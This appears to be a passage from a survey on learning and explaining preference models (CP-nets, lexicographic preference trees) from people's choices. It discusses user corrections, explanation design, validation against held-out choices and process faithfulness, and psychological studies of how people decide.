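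The following year, Labernia, Yger and colleagues (2018) published a version that asks questions, *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences*. The method accounts for contradictory preferences when searching for the attributes that influence others, and they again report tests on synthetic and real data.

Treating disagreement as noise suits a shop that needs one default ranking for everyone. But the group's ranking can be a poor guide to what an individual wants, as with the buyers of red and blue cars.

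### What the question counts leave out

These bounds don't account for some questions being harder than others, or for answers becoming less reliable as the person tires. A tired person may start clicking at random or always pick the option on the left. In another of Koriche and Zanuttini's examples, a single choice among three flights leads to 14 follow-up questions. Few travellers would answer that many after every booking. A designer could spread the questions over several visits and repeat a few early ones near the end to check whether the answers have become less consistent.

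Halving can also produce strange options, because it combines half of one option with half of another. Seven dinner features that are each sensible may make an odd meal together, and a car with mixed features may be impossible to build. The person then has to imagine a choice she would never face, and her answer may be a poor guide to her usual taste. The program can skip impossible combinations and divide the attributes differently, but this takes some extra questions. Swap pairs are easier to compare, but she still has to read all the features the two options share, since any of them might matter.

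The theory also assumes that asking a question doesn't change the answer. Questions 2 and 3 about the wine differ only in the main dish, so a diner who sees them one after the other may think the dish is supposed to matter. The program would then add an arrow that its own questions had suggested. Mixing in questions about other attributes would make the change of dish less noticeable. A designer could also ask different people the same questions in different orders. If the learned nets vary systematically with the order, some of the arrows result from how the questions were asked.

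### When to stop asking

An exact method stops when only one net fits the answers, but the resulting net depends on the assumed limit on parents. Guerin and colleagues stop asking about an attribute after a fixed number of answers. They found that 8 to 14 answers often worked best, and called the choice "something of an art". This range comes from random nets and simulated answers, so it is only a starting point for an interview with a person.

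For most software, it makes more sense to stop asking when no remaining answer could change what the program will do. If a restaurant serves only fish tonight, the program doesn't need to ask which wine the diner prefers with meat. A configurator that only has to find the best option needs one row of each table, the one that applies once it has set the parents to their best values. A program that ranks a whole catalogue needs many more rows.

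The designer can check the net by setting aside some random pairs of the options the program will compare. If the net correctly predicts the person's answers for all 20 of 20 such pairs, the designer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 14% of all such pairs, counting undecided pairs as failures. Lowering that figure to below 5% requires 59 pairs without a failure, which is more questions than the longest interview for a ten-attribute net with one parent per attribute. The person's later choices can replace some of these questions, provided the program records its prediction before she chooses and doesn't show it to her.

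## Showing the model to the person and taking corrections

Held-out choices show how often a model is wrong, but rarely which rule is at fault. If the program shows the person the model and lets her change it, she can sometimes find and correct that rule. A car buyer who reads that expensive sedans rank above cheap ones can say at once whether that is right, while the program might need several more questions to find out.

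### The ILPref loop

Allen, Moussa and Liu built their 2019 prototype, ILPref, around this idea. It works in rounds:

1. The program shows the person two cars at a time, and she picks the one she prefers.
2. It learns an LP-tree from her answers with a greedy method.
3. It draws the tree, and she expands the branches she wants to see.
4. She corrects the order of the attributes, or the order of an attribute's values.
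5. The program learns again with her corrections as hard constraints. Every new tree must obey them, however many of her choices it then gets wrong.

She decides when to stop. Expanding one branch at a time helps with conditional trees, which can have over a hundred nodes.

Hard constraints can conflict. If the buyer says in different rounds that price matters more than body type, body type more than transmission, and transmission more than price, no flat list can satisfy all three constraints. The program has to detect the cycle and tell her about it, or it will have no model to show her in the next round.

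The prototype handled trees and forests but not CP-nets. Allen, Moussa and Liu left a user study for future work, and none seems to have followed. *On learning and visualizing lexicographic preference trees* (Moussa, 2019) describes a web system that collects choices through a game and draws several kinds of tree, but its experiments test learning algorithms on data from randomly generated flat lists. *Probabilistic Lexicographic Preference Trees* (Liu and Truszczynski, 2021) is about how hard it is to compute the best options in trees with probabilities. So it is still unknown whether people read these drawings correctly, and whether their corrections make the predictions better or worse.

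### Showing a forest

For a forest, ILPref picks a few trees to represent the rest. It uses Kendall's tau to measure how much any two trees disagree, groups similar trees into clusters, and shows one tree from each cluster.

The three laptop lists from the discussion of Borda scores, which differ only in their order of importance, are few enough to do this by hand. They rank eight laptops, which form 28 pairs:

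| Lists compared | Pairs they order differently | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Price, battery, weight and price, weight, battery | 2 | 0.86 |
| Price, battery, weight and battery, price, weight | 4 | 0.71 |
| Price, weight, battery and battery, price, weight | 6 | 0.57 |

If the program makes two clusters, it groups the lists that start with price. The person then sees one of them beside the list that starts with battery life. She can tell from this that her choices don't determine whether price or battery life matters more to her, and she may be able to decide that herself.

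The program should at least print the size of each cluster, since the recommendation depends on how all the trees vote. It is less clear what a correction to one representative should change. Suppose she moves price above battery life in the second list. If the program changes only that cluster, then in a larger forest a tree from another cluster may still vote against her correction. If it changes every tree, the forest may lose the disagreement between trees that let it represent a trade-off between price and battery life.

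### Explaining one result

Someone who doesn't want to study a whole model may still ask why one option ranks above another. In an LP-tree, the explanation is the first attribute on which the two options differ. For example, the conditional tree learned from the buyer's nine choices ranks an expensive automatic sedan above a cheap manual one. Both cars are sedans, so the first difference is price, and the sedan branch ranks expensive above cheap. The cars also differ in transmission, but the explanation should leave that out because it didn't affect the ranking.

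The program should also show her the two choices behind the sedan rule, so that she can check whether she clicked by mistake.

In a CP-net, the explanation is a flipping sequence. In the dinner example where the wine should match the dish, the net entails that fish with red wine is better than meat with white:

1. With meat, she prefers red wine to white, so meat-red is better than meat-white.
2. With the same wine, she prefers fish to meat, so fish-red is better than meat-red.

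An LP-tree with the dish on top ranks these two dinners the same way, and its explanation has one step, which is that she prefers fish to meat. The CP-net's explanation has two steps and goes through a third dinner that she didn't ask about. But each step is a row of a table that she can accept or reject, so if she disagrees with the result, the program can ask her about those two rows.

There can be several sequences for the same result, and some are needlessly confusing. In the evening dress example, one sequence from the all-white suit to the all-black one changes the red shirt to white and back. But changing the jacket and then the trousers, without changing the shirt, is also a valid sequence. A program should therefore look for a shortest sequence instead of showing the first one it finds.

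When the net leaves two options incomparable, the program has no sequence to show. In a net without arrows, it can show one attribute on which the first option is better and another on which the second is better, and explain that the net doesn't rank either attribute above the other. In a net with arrows, a short explanation is harder to find because the program has to convince the reader that no sequence exists.

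*Explaining Qualitative Preference Models* (Visser, Hindriks and Jonker, 2012) shows which attributes belong in an explanation when some attributes aren't ranked against each other. Suppose a shopper ranks price above battery life and battery life above colour. She also ranks weight above colour, but hasn't said how weight compares with price or battery life. Laptop A is cheaper, lasts longer and has the better colour, while laptop B is lighter. The model can't rank the laptops, and the explanation is the conflict between price and weight. It omits battery life because price, which matters more, already favours A. It omits colour because price and weight both outrank it.

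Their models can also count goals of equal importance. If one laptop meets three goals and another meets two, the explanation lists only the goals that one of them meets and the other doesn't. A tie also needs an explanation, which is that each laptop meets the same number of goals that the other misses.

### Giving a reason with a correction

Visser and colleagues also have the person give explanations to the program. If she disagrees with a result, the program asks her why and uses her answer to identify which part of the model to change.

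Suppose a flat list puts body type above price and ranks minivans above sedans. The buyer says she would rather have a cheap sedan than an expensive minivan. The program asks why, and she says that the sedan is cheaper. The list already ranks low prices above high ones, so the program asks about the attribute that overruled price: what about body type? She can answer in three ways, each with different consequences:

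| Her answer | Change to the model | Cheap minivan or cheap sedan? |
|---|---|---|
| Price matters more to me | Price moves above body type | Minivan |
| Body type doesn't matter to me | Body type is removed | Tie |
| I like these two body types equally | The program asks her to explain further | Depends on her explanation |

Her choice alone fits any of these answers, so a program that learned only from it would have to guess. If she gives a reason that isn't in the model, such as boot size, the program adds it. The process continues until the model ranks the two cars as she does, for the same reasons.

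This works only if her reason has one of the forms the model allows. She might answer that body type usually matters more, but that the minivan was far too expensive. A lexicographic model with two price bands can't represent this trade-off. The program would probably make price the most important attribute, which is a much stronger claim than she intended. Visser and colleagues also leave open how to keep her earlier statements valid when a later one changes the order of importance. They describe the dialogue in detail but hadn't implemented or tested it.

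Researchers outside this literature have continued to collect reasons along with choices. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) compared three kinds of question, with participants playing mushroom foragers. Some participants only chose between mushrooms, others also gave preferences over features, and a third group added descriptions in words. The researchers recorded how long participants took, to see whether the extra detail required more effort. But each participant answered for six tastes that the researchers had supplied, so the study can't show what happens when a person's reasons conflict with her own habits.

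### What people want from the interface

*Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) reports three studies on how to bring a program's model closer to the way people think about their preferences. The first is the holiday study described earlier. Participants generally liked the easy tasks best, but they also liked searching for a holiday by changing one attribute at a time, which took more effort than ordering the values of each attribute (3.0 against 2.0 on a seven-point scale). They liked giving feedback with an adjustable cartoon face about as much as using an ordinary rating scale, although the face took more effort. Pommeranz and colleagues suspected that people will do extra work if it lets them express more.

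In the second study, 41 people rated 30 songs and 30 pictures of famous people online. They had to give a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a neutral rating, and could then add stars, the cartoon face and finally their own words. Most ratings stopped at the thumb. People gave more detail about things they owned, knew or had an opinion on. This suggests that when a program shows a person a learned tree, she will mostly correct the parts she already has views about. If she leaves a branch alone, she may have no opinion on it, so the program shouldn't record her silence as approval.

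The third study comes closest to ILPref. Eight participants tried four interfaces for job preferences, then redesigned them in two groups. One interface was a chat with a virtual job agent, played by a hidden researcher. In another, they wrote preferences on notes and dragged the important ones upwards. A third used a ready-made profile, such as family or career, to fill in a list of preferences that participants could edit and reorder. The fourth displayed job offers as bar charts that grew or shrank as participants changed the importance of their interests.

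The profile interface was in effect a flat list that the user could correct, because it ranked the job offers lexicographically and reordered them after each change. Participants liked having a starting point, but had trouble choosing a single profile, and some didn't realise that the offers were in order. Across all four interfaces, they most valued seeing how a change in their preferences affected the offers. Both groups' redesigns showed underlying interests, preferences and job offers together.

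ILPref could follow this advice by listing the top few cars beside the tree and updating them whenever the user moves an attribute. A person who can't judge whether price belongs above body type may still notice that the new list is full of cars she would never buy. But the evidence for this design is thin, because the eight participants entered preferences for a fictional 35-year-old father, and none of them corrected a model that a program had learned from their own choices.

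### Choosing which explanation to show

A shorter explanation may not be easier to understand, although the explanations above assume that short is good. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2026) gives two explanations of why a Sudoku cell must contain a 6. The first uses eight filled-in cells and a single rule about a block. The second uses four filled-in cells and three rules, two about blocks and one about a row. The second has fewer parts, seven instead of nine, but Foschini and colleagues consider the first easier to understand.

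Their program learns such preferences from choices between two explanations. It gives each kind of part a weight and ranks the explanation with the lowest total weight first. If every weight starts at 1, that is the seven-part explanation. When the user picks the nine-part one instead, the basic learning rule lowers the weights of the kinds of part her choice has more of and raises the weights of those it has fewer of. With a step of 0.1, two such choices lower the weight of a filled-in cell to 0.2 and raise the weights of block and row rules to 1.2. The nine-part explanation then totals 2.8 and the seven-part one 4.4. The improved version also rescales the counts and never offers an explanation that is no better than the other on any count.

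Thirty people trained the program and then compared its explanations with the smallest ones on a new puzzle. After ten training questions, they picked the smallest explanation in 52% of cases and the learned one in 25%. After 30 questions, they picked the learned one in 71% of cases and the smallest in 11%, with no preference in the rest. So most of them clearly wanted something other than the smallest explanation, but learning what they wanted took more questions than many users would tolerate.

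The study doesn't establish that people differ in the explanations they want. Foschini and colleagues didn't compare one person's learned costs with another's, so all 30 participants may have shared a liking for explanations with few rules. They could test for differences by showing each participant explanations learned from someone else and checking whether she picks them less often than those learned from her.

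Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026), in *PREF-XAI*, also tailor explanations to the user. Their explanations are if-then rules that explain the output of a neural network. The user ranks a few rules, and the program infers how much weight she gives to each feature and to qualities such as brevity. All of their users are simulated, with weights drawn at random, so the differences between users are built into the experiment.

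A learned model shown to a person can have partly wrong weights even when its ranking is almost correct. In one of Greco and colleagues' examples, a simulated user ranked ten of 15 rules that explain why a tumour was classified as benign. The program's ranking of all 15 differed from the user's true one only in the order of three neighbouring pairs. (Greco and colleagues give the rank correlation as 0.41, but swapping three neighbouring pairs among 15 rules gives 0.94.) However, brevity had the largest weight in the user's true preferences but a weight of zero in the learned ones, and a statistical measure that the user almost ignored received one of the largest weights.

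The same can happen with an LP-tree. If nearly all the expensive cars in the record have large engines, a tree may put engine size where the buyer was thinking of price and still predict her choices well. Her correction is especially valuable here, because the corrected tree fits the recorded choices about equally well and will predict better once the shop stocks a cheap car with a large engine.

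### When a correction contradicts the choices

Other corrections are costly. Suppose the buyer who made the nine car choices looks at her tree and says that price matters more than body type, and that cheaper is always better. Here is what happens if the program learns again with her statement as a hard constraint:

| | Choices right without the constraint | Choices right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Best flat list | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
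| Conditional tree | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

With price at the top, the model gets choices 2, 8 and 9 wrong. Her statement combined two claims, that price matters more than body type and that cheaper is always better. Of the three choices, only choice 2 contradicts the first claim, because she took an expensive minivan over a cheap sedan. In choices 8 and 9 she took an expensive sedan over a cheap one, which contradicts the second.

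The program can follow the statement, as ILPref does. This makes sense if the statement is about what she wants from now on. For example, someone who has just lost her job may now want price to come first. It also makes sense when the record is a poor guide to her taste, for instance because she was buying for someone else or the cheap cars were out of stock.

Obeying the choices is better if the software only has to predict what she will do and her circumstances haven't changed. People can be wrong about their own reasons, and asking for reasons can itself change what they say they like. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had students rate strawberry jams. Those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with experts' ratings than those who didn't analyse their reasons. This doesn't prove that the second group knew their own tastes better, since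 those tastes may differ from the experts'. But it is a reason not to assume that a person is right about what matters to her.

Choices are also imperfect evidence of a person's preferences. Pommeranz and colleagues review evidence that people often construct their preferences while they decide, so the preferences they express depend on how the question is asked. In studies by Fischer and colleagues, people gave the most prominent attribute more weight when choosing between options than when adjusting one option to match another. A lexicographic tree learned from choices could therefore exaggerate the importance of its top attribute, and a buyer who says the tree overemphasizes body type may be right. Simon and colleagues found that while people were making a decision, they came to like the attributes of their chosen option more and those of the rejected options less.

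A compromise is to count the statement as a certain number of choices. In the example, the conditional tree fits three fewer choices when it follows the buyer's statement, so the statement prevails if it counts for four or more choices but not if it counts for two or fewer. The right number is a guess, but this method lets enough contrary choices override the statement, whereas a hard constraint would still hold after fifty.

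The best response is usually to ask her again about a specific case. The program can offer her an expensive minivan and a cheap sedan that are otherwise the same, ideally with real prices, since "expensive" may have meant something different to her in each answer. It should hide the tree while she chooses, because a choice she makes while looking at the tree is weaker evidence that the tree is right. Pommeranz and colleagues cite a finding by Kramer that consumers are more likely to take a recommendation that matches their measured preferences when they can easily see how those preferences were measured.

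If she takes the sedan this time, choice 2 was probably a slip or her taste has changed, and the program can move price up. If she takes the minivan again, the program should show her both choices next to her statement and ask whether to follow the choices or the statement. She may decide that price matters most only above a certain amount, in which case the program should change the price bands and keep the order of attributes. The program should store her choices and statements separately, with dates, so that it can undo a correction she later regrets.

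## Testing whether the model matches how the person decides

Even after a person has corrected her model, it can predict her new choices badly, or predict them well by steps that aren't hers. *Held-out accuracy* is the share of comparisons outside the learning data that the model gets right. *Process faithfulness* is the degree to which the model's steps match the steps by which the person decides. A recommender may need only accuracy, but anyone who reads a tree to find out why a person chooses as she does needs both.

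### Same choices, different reasons

Suppose a shopper has made four choices between laptops:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cheap, long battery life, heavy | expensive, short battery life, light |
| 2 | cheap, long battery life, light | expensive, short battery life, light |
| 3 | cheap, long battery life, light | cheap, short battery life, heavy |
| 4 | cheap, short battery life, light | expensive, short battery life, heavy |

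At least three rules reproduce all four choices. She may compare price first, then battery life, then weight, or she may start with battery life, then compare price, then weight. Or she may count the attributes on which each laptop is better and take the one with more. The laptop she chose was never worse on price or battery life, so we can't tell from these choices which rule she uses. If the shop keeps offering her pairs like these, each rule will also predict all her held-out choices.

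Statisticians call this *non-identifiability*: the data don't determine which model is right. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, describe the cause as a fundamental challenge for inferring preferences from choices, since options typically differ in many ways at once. For this shopper, two more questions would be enough if she answers without mistakes:

| Question | Price first | Battery life first | Count |
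|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, short, heavy or expensive, long, light? | cheap | expensive | expensive |
| Cheap, short, light or expensive, long, heavy? | cheap | expensive | cheap |

Some different rules lead to the same choice every time. For example, an additive model with weights of 4, 2 and 1 always gives the same choices as the price-first list. A shopper who checks the price and stops would therefore always buy the same laptop as one who weighs everything up.

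A researcher can still tell them apart by changing the options. If she keeps shrinking the price difference, the shopper who adds up will at some point take the longer battery life, while the shopper who follows a strict list never will. The researcher can also watch how each shopper decides, for example by hiding every value behind a box that they have to click open. When the prices differ, the list follower can stop after opening two boxes, while the shopper who adds up needs to open all six.

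### A test procedure

A test of both accuracy and process faithfulness could go as follows:

1. Before learning, set aside some of the person's choices at random, plus every choice that involves certain options, so that part of the test uses options the model has never seen.
2. Repeat some questions on another day, with the two options in swapped positions.
3. Fit the rival models to the same data, along with simple baselines, such as an additive model and a rule that uses only one attribute.
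4. Find pairs on which the most accurate models disagree. Write down each model's prediction, then ask the person about several of these pairs.
5. If two models agree on every pair, widen the range of options or record which values she looks at.

The repeated questions show the highest accuracy any model could reach. If the person makes random mistakes with probability *e*, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If 18% of her repeated answers differ, *e* is 10%, so even a perfect model would predict only 90% of her answers. A model with 88% accuracy could then improve by only two percentage points.

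The baselines show that a model can score well with little information about a person's preferences. Suppose someone follows a flat list exactly and every attribute has three equally common values. Her top attribute then decides two-thirds of random pairs. A rule that uses only this attribute and guesses at random on the other pairs is right 83% of the time, although it contains nothing about the rest of her list.

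Step 4 is necessary because rival rules rarely predict opposite choices on random pairs. With four such attributes, a flat list and a simple count do so in only one pair in eight, or about 14 of the 115 choices in a test set. The researcher should also use several conflicting pairs, because people make mistakes. If the person errs at random on a tenth of her answers, one answer points to the wrong rule 10% of the time, while the majority of five answers does so about 1% of the time.

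The instructions also need care, because training people to follow a choice rule, or rewording the question, can make their answers fit that rule better. A good fit after such training is weak evidence that they would have used the rule without it.

### How often people decide on one reason

The best-known psychological argument for list-like rules is Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996). Their *take-the-best* rule checks clues in order of reliability and stops at the first one that separates the options. To judge which of two German cities is larger, it first checks whether either is the capital. In computer simulations, it did at least as well as multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together. The simulations showed that deciding on one reason can work well, but not how many people decide that way. The question of which city is larger also has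 a correct answer, unlike a preference between two laptops.

In *Assessing the Empirical Validity of the "Take-the-Best" Heuristic as a Model of Human Probabilistic Inference*, Bröder (2000) tested 210 people in four experiments and rejected the idea that everyone uses the take-the-best rule. Up to 28% of participants in one experiment and 53% in another behaved like users of the rule, and people seemed to switch to it when information cost money. Similarly, in the consumer studies described earlier, a lexicographic model predicted best for a sizeable minority. So a researcher has to test each person separately, and can't assume that someone who uses a rule in one task will use it in another.

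Comparisons of learning programs provide less evidence about how people decide, even when the data are people's own choices. *Learning Binary Preference Relations* (Qomariyah and Kazakov, 2017) compared statistical and logic-based learners on people's choices among cars and sushi. These data are more relevant than comparisons derived from class labels, but accuracy only shows which program predicts better. If a logic-based program did as well as a statistical one, its rules would be easier to read, but that wouldn't show that people used those rules to choose.

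### What people mean by "I prefer fish"

A model can also misrepresent a person by misreading what she tells it. Da Silva Neves and Kaci (2009), in *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics*, compared four ways to read a statement such as "I prefer fish to meat":

- *All else equal*: a fish menu is better than a meat menu with the same wine and dessert. CP-nets use this reading.
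- *Strong*: every fish menu is better than every meat menu. An LP-tree reads its top attribute this way.
- *Optimistic*: at least one fish menu is better than every meat menu.
- *Pessimistic*: at least one meat menu is worse than every fish menu.

Thirty first-year psychology students in Toulouse ranked eight menus, which combined fish or meat, white or red wine, and ice cream or cake. They also compared 31 pairs, made up of all 28 pairs of menus and three pairs of single values, such as fish and meat. The researchers discarded answers of "equally preferred" and "incomparable". From the rest, they derived between three and seven general statements for each student, out of 18 possible ones. They then used each reading to turn the statements back into a ranking and compared it with the student's own:

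| Reading | Students whose statements had no consistent ranking | Average error for the favourite menu | Average error over all ranked menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All else equal | 36.6% | 1.5 places | 2.44 places |
| Strong | 10% | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 0.62 | 2.54 |
| Optimistic | 0% | 0.55 | 2.53 |

Da Silva Neves and Kaci conclude that the optimistic and pessimistic readings are psychologically more plausible than the other two. Those readings do better in the first two columns of figures, but the all-else-equal and strong readings do slightly better in the last. The researchers report a significant difference between the strong and pessimistic readings in that last column and treat it as support for their conclusion, although the strong reading has the smaller error.

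The optimistic reading is also very hard to contradict. It compares only the best fish menu with the best meat menu, so either "fish over meat" or "meat over fish" is true for any ranking without ties, even a random one. A random ranking of the eight menus would satisfy one of these two statements only 12.5% of the time under the all-else-equal reading, and 2.9% of the time under the strong one.

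The first column has a bigger problem. A ranking that puts every fish menu above every meat menu also puts fish first when all else is equal. So if a student's statements contradict each other under the all-else-equal reading, they must also do so under the strong reading. The strong reading must therefore fail at least as often on the same statements, but in the table it fails for 10% of students and the all-else-equal reading fails for 36.6%. The two labels may be switched. If so, the study counts more against the strong reading used for the top attribute in LP-trees than against CP-nets.

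None of the readings reproduced the students' full rankings well. Two random rankings of eight menus without ties differ by an average of 2.6 places per menu, only slightly more than the errors in the last column. The comparison is rough because the derived rankings contained ties. Still, the study gives no good reason to choose one reading over another. It would be safer to ask each person what she means, for example whether she would still take fish if it came with the wrong wine and dessert.

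### Asking people to draw their own network

Allen, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling*, argue that predicting past choices isn't enough to validate a preference model, and that researchers need controlled experiments with people. Researchers who rely on existing data may introduce bias while cleaning it, mistake a correlation for a cause, or test a model in a different context from the one that produced the data. The group, which included psychologists and computer scientists, designed an experiment to test whether a person's choices are consistent with a given model.

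In a drawing exercise on Allen's tutorial slides, participants filled in a template to map their own decisions as a CP-net, after an explanation that used sandwiches as the example. This seems a direct way to compare a person's choices with her account of them. But Siler cites work by Allen, Chen and colleagues and an unpublished master's project by John Fike as suggesting that non-experts often struggle with such tasks. The networks they produce may not match even the preferences they claim to have, let alone their choices.

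It's unclear how much of this failure is due to poor self-knowledge. A participant may know that she wants red wine with meat and still draw the arrow backwards. Zitis (2018), in the Greek thesis *Αναπαράσταση πραγματικών προτιμήσεων χρηστών σε δίκτυα προτιμήσεων υπό συνθήκη* ("Representing users' real preferences in conditional preference networks"), tried an existing program for drawing CP-nets with five volunteers. It was easy to delete a whole network by accident, and networks with more than seven attributes became hard to read. In a fairer exercise, participants would first draw a network for a fictional person whose rules they have in front of them. Those who can't do that have trouble with the notation, regardless of how well they know their own preferences.

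Zitis also describes how Elena Papageorgiou, who worked with Michael on learning CP-nets, tested her program on choices that people made between pictures. The program was considerably less accurate on these choices than on simulated ones. When participants repeated the task, they didn't make the same choices. She also suspected that some pictures looked too similar and that her settings weren't the best. Accuracy improved when she used only the answers that people had given consistently.

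That improvement is hard to interpret. Dropping inconsistent answers removes careless clicks, but it also removes the pairs people find difficult, which may be the ones a CP-net gets wrong. It is better to keep all the answers and compare the program's accuracy with how often people agree with themselves.

### Simplifying each feature, then combining them

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to learn how people decide as well as what they choose. In its two-stage model, the person first simplifies each feature with a rule of her own, such as ignoring it or noting only whether a patient has any dependents. She then combines the simplified features to reach a decision. How she simplifies one feature can depend on the value of another.

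Cousins and colleagues derive this structure from five axioms about the probability that a person picks one option over another:

- *Complementarity*: the order in which she sees the two options makes no difference.
- *Weak transitivity*: the probabilities for A over B and for B over C determine the probability for A over C.
- *Codomain span*: for any option and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is another option that it beats with that probability.
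- *Noninteractive compositionality*: if you know the effect of changing one feature and the effect of changing another, you can work out the effect of changing both.
- *Conditionally interactive compositionality*: the same, except that a few context features may affect how the others count.

The first three axioms imply that every option has a score, and that the probability of picking A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. An S-shaped curve turns the difference into a probability. In the *Bradley–Terry* model, this is the standard logistic curve, so a difference of one point gives a probability of 73%. If A is one point above B and B is one point above C, then A is two points above C, and the person picks A over C 88% of the time.

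The fourth axiom makes each score a sum with one term per feature. Replacing it with the fifth lets those terms depend on the context features. The resulting model is additive but flexible, because a second dependent doesn't have to count as much as the first.

### Who should get the kidney?

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on data that Boerstler and colleagues had collected for *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). Participants read descriptions of two patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. Study One had 15 participants and Study Two had 40, and they answered 60 questions a day for ten days. Patients in Study One had four features, each with three possible values: number of dependents, decades of life gained from the transplant, alcoholic drinks per day, and crimes committed. The features in Study Two were elderly dependents, years of life gained,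 time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, and obesity.

Six questions appeared twice every day to measure consistency. Cousins and colleagues removed these, along with sessions in which participants failed attention checks. This left about 383 answers per person in Study One and 330 in Study Two. They fitted a separate model to each person, using 70% of the answers to learn and 30% to test, and repeated this 20 times with different splits. They also created five simulated decision makers who followed rules that people had reported in interviews about kidney allocation. The table shows average accuracy for some of the models:

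| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (an additive model) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Drift diffusion (also uses response times) | 89% | 88% | – |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model was at most one percentage point better than ordinary logistic regression at predicting people's answers. Its advantage was clearer for the simulated decision makers, whose rules it was designed to find. The main reason to use it is therefore what we can learn from its rules.

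There may have been little accuracy left to gain. Boerstler and colleagues reported that participants changed their answers to controversial repeated questions about 10–18% of the time. If that is the chance that two answers to the same question differ, the accuracy ceiling for those questions is between 90% and 95%. It is probably higher for random pairs, which are easier on average.

Cousins and colleagues describe the rules for one participant, P4. Dependents and alcohol counted most, and past crimes hardly mattered. Going from no dependents to one made a much larger difference than going from one to two. The extra life from the transplant mattered only when a patient had no dependents. Logistic regression identified the important features but didn't capture the threshold at one dependent or the condition on extra life. A decision tree captured both but didn't show that crimes were mostly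 irrelevant.

These findings about P4 need a further test. The two-stage model predicted 78% of P4's answers, logistic regression 76% and the decision tree 70%, so accuracy is little reason to prefer the two-stage model to logistic regression. The method also selected exactly one context feature for every real participant, so it would have produced a conditional model even for someone whose preferences didn't depend on context, though the differences between contexts might then be small.

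Two kinds of question would test the threshold. In both, one patient takes two drinks a day and the other takes none. In the first kind, the patient who drinks has one dependent and the other has none. In the second, the patient who drinks has two and the other has one. If P4 counts every dependent equally, P4 should favour the same patient both times. If P4 cares only whether a patient has any dependents, the extra dependent may outweigh the drinking in the first kind of question but shouldn't in the second. Cousins and colleagues say that their claims about interpretability need user studies.

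A person may not want software to follow even a faithful model of how she decides. The 2025 preprint of the paper points out that people use some shortcuts only because they are tired or because of how a question is framed. It suggests learning these shortcuts to identify them, then replacing them with a rule the person endorses. This would make the model less faithful to how she decides, so a designer should label the replacement clearly and test it against her considered judgement instead of her past choices.

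### What this means for lexicographic models

None of the rival models in the kidney experiments was lexicographic, so the results don't show whether an LP-tree would have done better or worse. But the axioms exclude a person who follows a strict list without mistakes, because codomain span requires every probability between 0 and 1 to occur. Such a person always picks the better option and can be undecided only about ties.

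The two-stage model can still match such a person's choices, because its weights can be steep enough to reproduce a flat list. Two of the five simulated decision makers followed lists. One checked for dependents first, then life years gained, then waiting time. The two-stage model predicted both of them better than logistic regression and a neural network did. Its success with real participants is therefore not evidence that they weighed everything up.

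The rules that people report cause varying degrees of trouble for lexicographic models. A threshold is easy to accommodate because the designer can replace the number of dependents with "none" and "any" before learning the tree. P4's condition also suits a tree, which could have dependents at the top and use life gained only on the branch for patients without dependents. Rules that count features are harder. One simulated decision maker picked whichever patient was better on more features, which a forest can do but a single LP-tree can't.

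A lexicographic model should be one of the candidates for each person, and simplifying the attributes first would make the test fair to it. Cousins and colleagues released the kidney data with their paper, so researchers could compare the candidates without recruiting anyone. A flat list, an LP-tree, a count and the two-stage model would probably agree on most of the recorded pairs. Researchers should then ask new participants about the pairs on which the models disagree.

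### Preferences that change with the options or the day

Sometimes no fixed order fits a person's choices, however well the researcher picks the attributes. Suppose a shopper is offered a cheap laptop with a short battery life and an expensive one with a long battery life, and takes the cheap one. The shop then adds a third laptop, which costs more than the second and has a slightly shorter battery life. Nobody should want the third laptop, but after it is added she takes the second instead of the cheap one. Psychologists call this the *attraction effect*.

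LP-trees, CP-nets, additive models and the two-stage model can't represent this switch. When Cousins and colleagues extend the two-stage model to larger sets of options, they assume that adding an option doesn't change the relative chances of picking the old ones. The "context" in their model is the other features of the same patient, such as dependents, not the other patients on offer.

Her choices needn't mean that her tastes have changed. In some cognitive models, people have stable preferences but see the value of each option only roughly, and use easy comparisons between options as extra evidence. An unattractive third option can therefore tip a close decision. If she knows only that the expensive laptop is clearly better than the new one, three rankings of the laptops are equally likely. The expensive laptop beats the cheap one in two of them, so the probability she gives to its being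 the better of the two should rise from a half to two-thirds.

Fitting cognitive models to people's choices takes a lot of computing, so researchers have mostly used simple versions of the Bradley–Terry model. Recent work replaces the full cognitive model with an approximation fast enough for preference learning. A designer who works with trees can at least check whether a third option changes the person's choice between two others by asking about the pair with and without it. If the answers differ more often than repeated answers to the pair alone do, a model learned from pairs may not predict what the person chooses from a larger set.

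A similar check can show whether a person's preferences are changing over time. If her inconsistent answers are random mistakes, two answers to the same question should differ as often when they are a day apart as when they are nine days apart. If her taste is drifting, they should differ more often as the gap grows. More data helps with random mistakes, but drift requires newer data. A program that learns from dated choices can give recent ones more weight, but the resulting tree describes what she prefers now, so someone has to keep testing it.

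## When a readable model gives grounds for trust

Most people who use a learned preference model will never run such tests. The usual argument for giving them a readable model is that they can judge it for themselves. It has four steps:

1. A person who can read the model can predict how it will rank two options.
2. If she can predict it, she can notice where it ranks options wrongly.
3. If she notices a mistake, she can correct the rule or ignore the recommendation.
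4. She therefore relies on the model where it is right and not where it is wrong.

In a short version of this argument for ILPref, Allen, Moussa and Liu write that explainable models are desirable when decision makers need to understand or even trust them. Each step of the argument is a claim about how people behave, so it can be false even when the model is as simple as a flat list.

### What makes trust warranted

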